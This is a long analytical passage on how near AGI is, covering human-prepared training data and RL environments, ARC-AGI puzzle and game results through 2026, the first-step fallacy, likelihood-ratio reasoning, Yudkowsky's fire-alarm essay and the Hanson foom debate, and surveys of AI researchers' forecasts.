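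General models also depend on answers that people write and rank. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how about 40 contractors wrote model answers to some 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to about 33,000. A second network learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to give answers that this network scored highly. The contractors preferred the resulting model even when it was a hundredth the size of the original GPT-3. These few tens of thousands of examples changed how the model behaved on almost every task, whereas the ImageNet competition needed over a million labelled pictures for one task.

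Such work has since become more specialised and more expensive. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, quoted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, attributes rising benchmark scores partly to billions of dollars spent on experts who write questions and example answers for exactly the abilities the benchmarks test.

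A newer form of preparation is the reinforcement learning environment, a simulated task with an automatic score. For example, a developer might build one to train a model to prepare budgets in a spreadsheet.

1. Engineers make a copy of the spreadsheet program, some starting files and a written request.
2. They write a checker, which inspects the finished file and returns 1 if the budget is right and 0 if it is wrong.
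3. The model tries the task several times. Its attempts differ because a program picks each token partly at random.
4. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25.

A model can learn to prepare a budget without being shown how, but someone still has to build the task and the checker. The method also requires a lot of computing power, since an attempt with thousands of steps may yield a single number to learn from.

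SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* credits this stage of training with 18 months of progress at OpenAI, which built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained network, GPT-4o. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year.

Boris Kriuk argues in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that dependence on people has grown with scale. He says the people who build, align and operate a leading model in 2026 outnumber those behind a narrow model of 2016 by orders of magnitude. But he is comparing totals, and the leading model attempts thousands of tasks instead of one, so the human effort per task has probably fallen a long way.

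Special preparation still helps where the relevant information is private. Partly (2026), a company that makes software for car repairers, trained a model over six years with the help of employees who took cars apart and labelled the pieces. In the company's own comparison, its model identified the exact variant of 19 cars in 20, while the best general model identified 4 in 20. The gap was smaller for finding the right part, at 75 percent against 63 percent. Partly had access to licensed data from manufacturers, while the general models had only the open web, so the comparison tests access to information at least as much as ability to learn.

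### Words read and words heard

A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on that amount of text. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many.

Part of this difference arises because the count leaves out what children see and touch. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight as the largest language models have read. Yet children born blind learn to talk, so sight can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3 also learned far more facts than any 13-year-old knows. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, says in Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and would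 not make the mistakes that models make.

The standard reply is that people don't start from nothing either, because evolution has supplied them with assumptions. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, recalling that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive. But he doubts that it explains mathematics or programming, which our distant ancestors didn't practise. If people learn these quickly too, he concludes, they probably have a better method of learning and not just useful inherited knowledge. The size of the genome supports this a little, because its 3 billion letters amount to less than a gigabyte, which is enough room for a good learning method but not for a large store of knowledge.

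A better reply is that people also learn from prepared material. Teachers choose texts, set exercises and mark the answers for 12 years or more, and trainee pilots practise in simulators that closely resemble reinforcement learning environments. Learning from prepared material is therefore compatible with general intelligence, although people need much less of it than the models do.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", bases its whole case against near AGI on this difference. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar imitated a large set of human games and then played against itself for 60,000 years of game time. The essay assumes, very generously, that a professional player has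 practised for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. That adds up to about 23 years of play, so the human learned more than 2,500 times as fast.

The essay also gives reasons why more data and computing cannot make up for slow learning, and a year later they have held up unevenly. The author asked why no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. The 3SUM algorithm and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are now counterexamples. The author also cited the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that repeating the growth in reinforcement learning so far would take a million new data centres and five times the world's electricity. Models have since improved enormously without that expansion, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, such as better methods.

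The point about missing data is stronger. There are almost no recordings of psychotherapy, private negotiations or workers using an obscure factory tool. A system that needs thousands of times as much experience as a person will never get enough from these sources. Many jobs also change as people do them. Some leading StarCraft players suspected that they had learned to beat AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly, while it learned nothing from its losses.

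The same author's follow-up, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, warned against confusing generalisation with a long list of skills. It pointed out that DeepMind trained a separate MuZero network on each of 57 Atari games, and that MuZero could not play a 58th. On 28 November, the author changed their forecast for AGI from a probability below 1 in 1,000 by the end of 2032 to one well under 1 in 5,000 by the end of 2034.

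However, the AlphaStar figure measures learning from scratch. The professional already knew about maps, armies and computer mice before first playing StarCraft, and a language model can likewise draw on what it learned earlier when it is given a new task. A fairer comparison would give the professional and the language model an unfamiliar task and count how many attempts each needs.

### Do practised skills carry over?

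Sutskever told Patel that AI companies have teams that only produce new training environments, and that he thinks they take inspiration, perhaps unintentionally, from the benchmarks they want to score well on. He compared the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Patel agreed that a student who also does well, but after only 100 hours of practice, would probably have the better career. On this account, a model can win programming contests and still, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

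A few days after the interview, Sutskever wrote on X that scaling current methods would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. In the interview he guessed that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues measured how far gains in mathematics carried over to other subjects in more than 20 models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that improved at mathematics gained little elsewhere. The researchers then trained one network on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other subjects, while imitating worked solutions often made it worse at them. Sutskever's first student therefore resembles some models more than others, and the way a model is trained seems to matter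 as much as the amount of training.

Models can also make up their own exercises. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model invent small programming puzzles and solve them, while an ordinary program ran the code to check the answers. The researchers supplied only one trivial example to start from. The model practised only on code, but its average score on mathematics tests rose by 15 points. It had already been pretrained on human text, and the method requires a reliable way to check answers, so it would not work for psychotherapy. For programming and mathematics, though, it removes much of the need for people to write the tasks.

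### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Patel's December essay turns the spending on environments into an argument about how near AGI is.

1. AI companies are paying to build particular skills into their models, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel.
2. A person does not need to rehearse every program that a future job might involve, but learns on the job.
3. If models were about to learn in this way, building the skills in beforehand would be pointless.
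4. So either the companies are wasting their effort or AGI is not imminent.

Patel illustrates the second step with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a system for it. Patel thinks the reply missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the next small task needs another dataset. In his view, human workers are valuable because nobody has to set up a training process for each task.

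Patel considers the objection that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than teaching it separately for every customer. He agrees for common tools such as browsers, but says most jobs depend on knowledge of a particular company, which nobody can build in beforehand. Others told him that the environments are a step towards an automated AI researcher that will then solve the learning problem. He replies that such a researcher would not need to practise making PowerPoint slides, and he finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve the problem.

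The third step of Patel's argument is the weak one. An environment that earns back its cost within six months is a good investment even for a company that expects human-like learners in two years. Companies are also unsure when such learners will arrive, and most would hedge. Their spending shows they did not expect such learners within months, which is a much weaker conclusion than Patel's.

Building skills into a model could also lead to learning on the job, although the argument treats the two as alternatives. Pretraining on varied text taught GPT-3 to learn from its prompt, and practice in thousands of different environments might similarly teach a model to adapt to a new one. Patel himself compares learning on the job to learning from prompts, and expects it to improve gradually too. He predicted that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning, but that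 reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

Researchers have tried two main ways of letting a finished model learn. One is to keep changing its connections. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a model read a passage, write its own study notes and train on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded the notes that led to better answers later. After training on its notes, the model correctly answered 47 percent of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

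The other way is to leave the connections unchanged and let the model keep records, as a person with a poor memory might. The best evidence on how well this can work comes from a test Chollet designed to measure how well systems learn new skills.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. As Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains, each puzzle uses grids of up to 30 by 30 squares in ten colours. The solver sees between two and six examples of an input and its output, works out the rule and applies it to a new input. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle. In this invented puzzle, digits stand for colours and 0 is an empty square:

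```
Example 1    0 3 0 0         0 0 0 0
             0 0 0 0   -->   0 0 0 0
             0 0 0 2         0 3 0 2

Example 2    4 0 0 0         0 0 0 0
             0 0 6 0   -->   0 0 6 0
             0 0 1 0         4 0 1 0

Test         7 0 0 2
             0 0 5 0   -->   ?
             7 0 0 8
```

Example 1 suggests that coloured squares fall to the bottom, but doesn't show what happens when there is already a square below. In Example 2 the 6 stays on top of the 1, so the squares stack. The rows of the answer are therefore 0 0 0 0, then 7 0 0 2, then 7 0 5 8. Two examples are enough for a person because everyone already knows how things fall. Chollet restricted the puzzles to such basic ideas about objects, shapes and numbers so that language and book learning wouldn't help.

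In a 2024 study at New York University, people solved an average of 64 percent of one public set of the tasks. That year GPT-4o scored about 5 percent on version 1 of the tests. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent, and 88 percent when it used 172 times as much computing. Several models now score 98.5 percent, according to *Results*, the score table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

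A far smaller system shows why a high score on version 1 proves little by itself. Cognizant's network has 75 million adjustable numbers, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and learned only from ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. Its designers built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids. In about four hours on a single chip, it learned from the puzzles and solved 76 percent of a public set. Chollet had warned in 2019 that data and built-in assumptions could produce skill like this. The same design scored only about 17 percent on version 2.

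ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but combines rules in more complicated ways. People solved every puzzle without training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's contest for open-source systems, gives a winning score of 24 percent at about $0.20 per puzzle. The winners generated many practice puzzles, and their system also retrained briefly on the examples in each new puzzle. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026, at $2.74 per puzzle. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8 percent.

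ARC Prize promised in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) to keep its main contest going until an efficient open-source system scored 85 percent. Four teams met that goal in 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent.

### Games without instructions

Version 3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games and doesn't tell players the rules or the goal. Chollet (2026) designed it to test whether a system can explore, work out the goal, predict the effects of its moves and plan. The score depends on how few actions the player needs, so trying every possible move leads to a low score. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Together they solved every game, though not every participant finished all of them. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1 percent.

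The models improved very quickly. ARC Prize now tests them in two ways. In its standard setup, the model receives the game and any notes it selected to carry forward. In the other, the model can use the memory features that its maker sells to all customers, which keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it gets too long.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the maker's memory features |
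|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the May score, and Faisal gives the latest ones. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, which The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous. That verdict was out of date in less than two months, and Claude Fable 5.2 now leads in the standard setup with 81.2 percent.

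Memory accounts for much of the change. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game with two settings that let it keep and condense its earlier reasoning. No leading model on the official table had got past that game's first level. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considered such settings fair because OpenAI had not developed them for his test. He ruled out software that contains knowledge of the games.

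GPT-6 Astra's results support the same conclusion. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. Its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the standard setup and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with the memory features. The model could apparently work out the games with little reasoning, as long as it kept track of what it had already worked out.

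The replays show something that looks a good deal like learning on the job. Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and the order of its next moves. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it run its own code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols, and it compared the predictions with what it saw. The network's connections did not change in either case.

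With the memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is a demanding standard because it includes only people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people. The old complaint that machines need vastly more experience than people is therefore false for these games, if one counts only experience of the game itself.

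People are still much cheaper than the models. The best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid participants about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed, so $18,817 would have paid for more than 1,000 successful attempts.

ARC Prize does not call the result AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite endings. The scored games are not public, so a model cannot memorise them, but an AI company could still build thousands of similar ones for practice. Faisal reports that version 4, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas rather than known ones.

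### What is left of the premise

In 2016 a learning system needed a separate dataset or simulator for each task, but today's general models no longer do. Astra learned to play the game with the guards in a single run, although nobody had prepared a dataset for it. The preparation now happens earlier and serves many tasks at once, as a person's schooling does, although it takes far more material than schooling does.

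The premise still holds best for work that leaves few records and has no automatic score, such as much of what therapists, negotiators and managers do. It also holds for knowledge that builds up over years. GPT-6 Astra got through a game by using notes, but a lawyer's feeling for a difficult client is hard to write down, and notes on ten years of clients would be slow to search and full of outdated information. Patel's claim would be fairly easy to test in an office. One copy of a model would work there for six months, keeping whatever records it chose, a new copy would get only the company's files, and the staff would judge which was the better colleague.

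## Does success or failure on one task say how near AGI is?

Some people conclude that AGI is near when a system wins at Go, or far when one fails a reading exam. Critics of AI objected to such inferences long before deep learning, though mostly to the optimistic ones.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s many researchers treated each new result as a first step towards a thinking machine. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this a fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus describing the belief that "we have been inching along a continuum" with AI at its end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

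A monkey climbing a tree does get closer to the moon, but climbing stops working at the top, and the height gained so far doesn't show that it will. Early success in AI could likewise come from a method that stops working far short of AGI, and Dreyfus thought it would fail at common sense.

The comparison shows that a small gain can be a dead end, but not that it must be. The first liquid-fuelled rocket, which Robert Goddard launched in 1926, rose about 12 metres, lower than many trees, yet later rockets reached the moon. An observer has to look at the method to tell whether a small gain is like the rocket's or the monkey's.

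Mitchell's own version of the fallacy is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. She names three systems that people had hailed as steps towards more general AI: Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson, and GPT-3. Five years later, general models owe very little to Deep Blue or Watson, but their developers still use the kind of pretraining that produced GPT-3. People had said much the same about all three systems, so nobody could have predicted this difference from the announcements.

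Mitchell also explains that people are so impressed by single results because they tend to assume that whatever is hard for them is hard in general. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and she asks for whom it is challenging. Marcus had pointed out that charades, which most families can play, was much harder for AI than Go.

Benchmark names can also mislead. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who call a routine UNDERSTAND and so assume what they ought to prove. He suggested naming it G0034 and then trying to convince someone that it understood anything. Mitchell makes the same point about tests such as RACE, whose full name includes "reading comprehension". A high score can lead to headlines saying that computers read better than people. XLNet scored high on RACE but did badly on Dunietz and colleagues' more searching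 questions.

### Performance and competence

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) warned against judging machines from small samples, the way people often judge one another. Brooks (2017) gives two everyday examples of how people do this. If a shop assistant sends a customer looking for an electrical fitting to the garden tools, the customer will ask someone else where to find the bathroom fixtures. If a stranger says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, listeners assume the stranger also knows what shape a Frisbee is, whether people can eat one and whether a three-month-old can play. The image classifiers of 2017 could caption the photograph but could not answer any of these questions.

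That example is out of date, because a single general model can now caption the photograph and answer the questions. But the habit still misleads people. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and zero for storing memories, a combination nobody would expect in a person. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) listed the mistake Brooks warned about among the main reasons predictions about AI go wrong.

The warning is about probabilities. A person who could caption the photograph correctly without knowing what a Frisbee is would be very unusual, but in 2017 such machines were normal. A correct caption is therefore strong evidence that a person has wider knowledge, but it was almost no evidence that a machine did.

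### Likelihood ratios, with an example

A likelihood ratio puts a number on this difference. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for using it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 25 percent probability means odds of 1 to 3.

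Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25 percent chance that AGI is near, meaning within ten years. A machine then succeeds at a narrow task. Success was likely anyway with enough prepared data and skilled engineers, so the forecaster puts its probability at 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.8 if it is far. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises them from 0.333 to 0.375, so the chance that AGI is near rises from 25 percent to 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27 percent.

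The forecaster gives machines a 0.6 chance of passing a broad test now if AGI is near, and a 0.1 chance if it is far. The first number isn't higher because machines might still fail the test a few years before AGI arrives. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values.

| Result | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if AGI is far | Likelihood ratio | Chance that AGI is near, starting from 25% |
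|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the narrow task | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 27% |
| Failure at the narrow task | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Pass on the broad test | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 67% |
| Failure on the broad test | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 13% |

Suppose there are 1,000 possible worlds, with AGI near in 250 and far in 750. Machines pass the broad test in 150 of the near worlds and 75 of the far ones, so AGI is near in two-thirds of the worlds where they pass. They succeed at the narrow task in 225 near worlds and 600 far ones, so AGI is near in about 27% of the worlds where they succeed, which is close to the 25% among all 1,000.

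On these numbers, Etzioni and his critic on LessWrong differed by two percentage points. Etzioni said that victories at games were not even an early warning, which amounts to a ratio of 1, and the critic said they were some evidence. A defeat would have been more informative. If DeepMind had worked on Go for years and failed, the chance would have dropped to 14 percent.

Ten narrow successes with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 each would together raise a probability of 25 percent to 52 percent, but only if they were independent, meaning that nine of them would not help anyone predict the tenth. Narrow successes are rarely independent. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, notes that the tasks models were then mastering had a lot in common. A new employee could have done them in the first five minutes on the job, and none required long stretches of trial and revision.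 The post compares them to tennis tournaments. Winning all four of the biggest is impressive, but it leads nobody to expect that the player would do well in the Tour de France.

### If a failure counts, so does a pass

Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote in 1631 that accusers treated both a bad life and a good life as evidence of a woman's guilt, since they believed witches pretend to be virtuous. Yudkowsky retells this in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* to introduce a rule of probability. The probability a forecaster gives a claim before a test must equal the average of the probabilities they would give it after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a test has two possible results and one would lower the probability, the other must raise it.

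The broad test follows this rule. The forecaster expects a pass 22.5 percent of the time and a failure 77.5 percent of the time, and 0.225 × 67 + 0.775 × 13 is about 25. A pass would raise the estimate by 42 points, while a failure would lower it by only 12, because a pass would be more surprising.

Sceptics who cited AI's failure at a task as evidence that AGI was far off have to count later success at that task as evidence that it is nearer. Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first course, and he called this a long way from AI that is better than people at writing AI. Models now write very large programs, so anyone who found his argument convincing then should think AGI is at least a little nearer now.

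One legitimate reason to discount a pass is that the test was easier than it looked. *The AI Progress Paradox* makes this argument about GPT-4's success on an advanced high-school biology exam. Almost everyone had thought the exam required substantial reasoning, but shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge were apparently enough.

But a forecaster who does this must also take back most of what earlier failures seemed to show. Suppose the forecaster decides that machines had a 0.5 chance of passing the broad test even if AGI was far, instead of 0.1. A pass then raises the chance that AGI is near only to 29 percent, but a failure would have lowered it only to 21 percent instead of 13.

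Someone can consistently think that failures matter more than passes. Suppose 95 percent of systems close to AGI would pass a certain exam, and so would 60 percent of systems nowhere near it. A pass would then raise a 25 percent probability that a system is close to AGI to 35 percent, while a failure would lower it to 4 percent. Davis's objection to science exams, that a program could pass them with very little everyday knowledge, fits this pattern. But it is inconsistent to think that a failure shows AGI is far off and that a pass would show nothing.

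Failure on a task is also better evidence about the system that failed than about when AGI will arrive. The leading models' low scores on ARC Prize's games in March 2026 were good evidence that those models were not general, but six months later GPT-6 Astra had almost mastered them.

### "No evidence that AGI is near" and "AGI is far"

An uninformative result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the probability that AGI is near. A forecaster who began at 25 percent stays at 25, and one who began at 60 stays at 60. If Etzioni was right about AlphaGo, neither forecaster can cite it as evidence that AGI is near or as a reason to expect a long wait.

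"No evidence" can also mean that people looked for signs of AGI and found none. This counts against near AGI, by an amount that depends on how reliably signs appear beforehand. Suppose a striking sign would have appeared by now with probability 0.3 if AGI is near and 0.1 if it is far. The likelihood ratio for its absence is 0.7 ÷ 0.9, which lowers a 25 percent chance that AGI is near to 21 percent. If the first probability were 0.95 instead of 0.3, the sign's absence would lower the chance to 2 percent. An argument from missing signs therefore needs a reason to think that clear signs would appear years ahead.

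### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that success or failure on one task would not show how near AGI is. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time.

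Yudkowsky argued that people do not want to look frightened when others seem calm. Visible smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets everyone leave without embarrassment, because they all know the others have heard it too. He thought nothing would do this for AGI. Any sign short of a working AGI would be like the smoke, and people would argue about what it meant.

Yudkowsky argues partly from history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky thinks people often say "fifty years" when they mean "I don't see how to do it", which feels the same whether the event is fifty years away or two. Most people are also in a worse position to judge than Wright and Fermi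 were, because the date depends on what the best-informed team knows, and others learn of it late.

A reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The player should expect twenty more rolls at every stage, even just before the last one, so each forecast is sound but gives no warning that the 1 is about to come up.

The Wright and Fermi cases show that experts can say "decades" when an event is close, but whether the word is worthless also depends on how often experts say it when the event is far away. Mitchell lists predictions that expected events too soon. Herbert Simon declared in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and several carmakers promised self-driving cars for 2020. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who expected AI later than he did, objected that missing evidence still counts, if only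 weakly.

Yudkowsky drew a better argument from a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One suggested a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other suggested scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy. Programs were then scoring between 50 and 60 percent.

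Within months a new method reached about 70 percent. The prediction seems to have held for its two years, but language models passed 90 percent in 2019, soon after that period ended. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who can say what will be impossible in ten years should be able to list things that will be impossible in two. This is a fair challenge, though not a decisive one. AGI requires many abilities together, so someone could be fairly sure that it won't arrive within ten years without knowing which ability machines will gain next.

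Yudkowsky's main prediction has held up. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists chess, Go, the Turing test and the creation of art among the achievements people had proposed as signs that AGI was imminent. Machines managed all of them without any general agreement that AGI was imminent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not produce agreement either. Yudkowsky also expected that calling AGI ten years away would become respectable only when AGI was very close, if at all. Hassabis now openly expects it within three years, so either that part of the essay was wrong or AGI is very close.

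### The exchange with Hanson over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky thought some successes were more informative than others. In the same essay, he wrote that people had mostly learned from Deep Blue's victory that chess was easier than they thought, because its techniques were of little use for anything else. He warned more generally that the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. AlphaGo's methods looked more general to him, so he thought people could learn more about AI than about Go from its victory.

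AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, seemed to him to settle part of an old argument. He and the economist Robin Hanson had debated whether a single AI project might suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, gave several reasons for counting the program on his side:

- DeepMind had made the design simpler, and the program had become stronger.
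- It played better without the knowledge that people had built up over centuries. Hanson had expected AI to depend heavily on such accumulated knowledge.
- A single laboratory had pulled far ahead without needing parts from a whole market of specialised suppliers.
- In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any.

He granted that the program was not a general AI. But he argued that if even general AI were going to advance slowly and one field at a time, narrow AI should not already be advancing like this. He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself. He answered that people had also needed centuries to learn Go, and that anyone who thought the real world would hold AI back should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

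Hanson had already replied to similar claims about the first AlphaGo. In *How Different AGI Software* he compared the range of a Go program to that of a single product, and the range of AGI to that of a nation's economy. A small, secretive team can sometimes make a sudden, large improvement to one product. Nations grow much more steadily because their growth combines many small improvements that firms share with each other. He saw no sign that AI was an exception, and he asked those who disagreed to collect data on software projects showing that it was.

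Hanson answered that computer science has always had simple, general tools that outdo people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that DeepMind had found another one in AlphaGo Zero. He thought most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, so one more was little evidence either way. He had always expected a new tool like this from time to time, so for him the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Averaged over all fields, he thought, progress had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

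Language models have been a better test of this disagreement than Go was. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it could also describe GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs without extra training on their tasks. This counts against Hanson's expectation that breadth would come from complicated combinations of tools.

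The industry, however, looks more like what Robin Hanson expected. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed within months of one another, and developers pay outside experts for knowledge of particular fields. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists what would change his mind, including single innovations that greatly improve a system. It also suggests tracking the automation of American jobs to measure progress.

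The two men hardly disagreed about what AlphaGo Zero had done. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about AGI often depend more on beliefs about how technology develops over the long run than on technical facts. This limits how far likelihood ratios can settle these disputes. Doctors who disagree about how common a disease is can still agree on how strongly a positive test points to it, because they have records of how often the test is right. No such records exist for AGI. As Yudkowsky wrote, one would need to watch a thousand Earths to learn whether a computer's victory at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI.

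### What makes a test informative

People can still choose tests whose results would probably differ depending on whether AGI is near or far off. In the worked example, the broad test was informative mainly because a machine was unlikely to pass it if AGI was far off.

One way to achieve this is to test a machine on many unrelated tasks. Suppose that a machine has a 0.95 chance of passing each of ten such tasks if AGI is near, and a 0.8 chance if it is far. Any one task is nearly useless as evidence. But the chance of passing all ten is 0.60 if AGI is near and 0.11 if it is far, so together they make a strong test. Four tennis tournaments would not work in the same way, because they are related tasks. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) mentions that some scholars suspect benchmarks have instead narrowed research to whatever a particular test contains.

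Novelty matters because a machine can answer familiar questions from memory or with shortcuts. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would be a highly novel task, but it would test only one field. Passing a reading exam with unpublished passages on many subjects would be less impressive but might be better evidence of generality.

A tester also needs to know how much people prepared the machine for the task. Brooks observed in 2017 that each new use of machine learning required special code, special training data and a custom design. With that much help, a machine is likely to succeed however far off AGI is. Chollet's rule for his games sensibly limits such help by allowing general memory features but no built-in knowledge of the games.

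None of this helps if people decide what a result means only after seeing it. The accusers Spee described could treat any behaviour as a sign of guilt because they never had to say beforehand what innocence would look like. A forecaster can avoid this by writing down, before the test, how likely a pass is if AGI is near and how likely it is if AGI is far. ARC Prize did part of this when it predicted that machines would keep needing more actions than people in its games, and Astra proved it wrong. But ARC Prize had not said what such a result would mean for the date of AGI, so people can still take it as a sign that AGI is near or that it is far.

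## How are dates for AGI estimated?

Forecasters need a method to estimate a date for AGI because no single test result provides one. Some have polled experts or compared AGI with other ambitious projects. Others have based their estimates on computing power or on trends in what models can do. The methods differ greatly in how much they rely on the achievements of existing systems, and one doesn't use those achievements at all.

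### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the first three rounds. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines beat human workers at every task. They had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. Others forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance:

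| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

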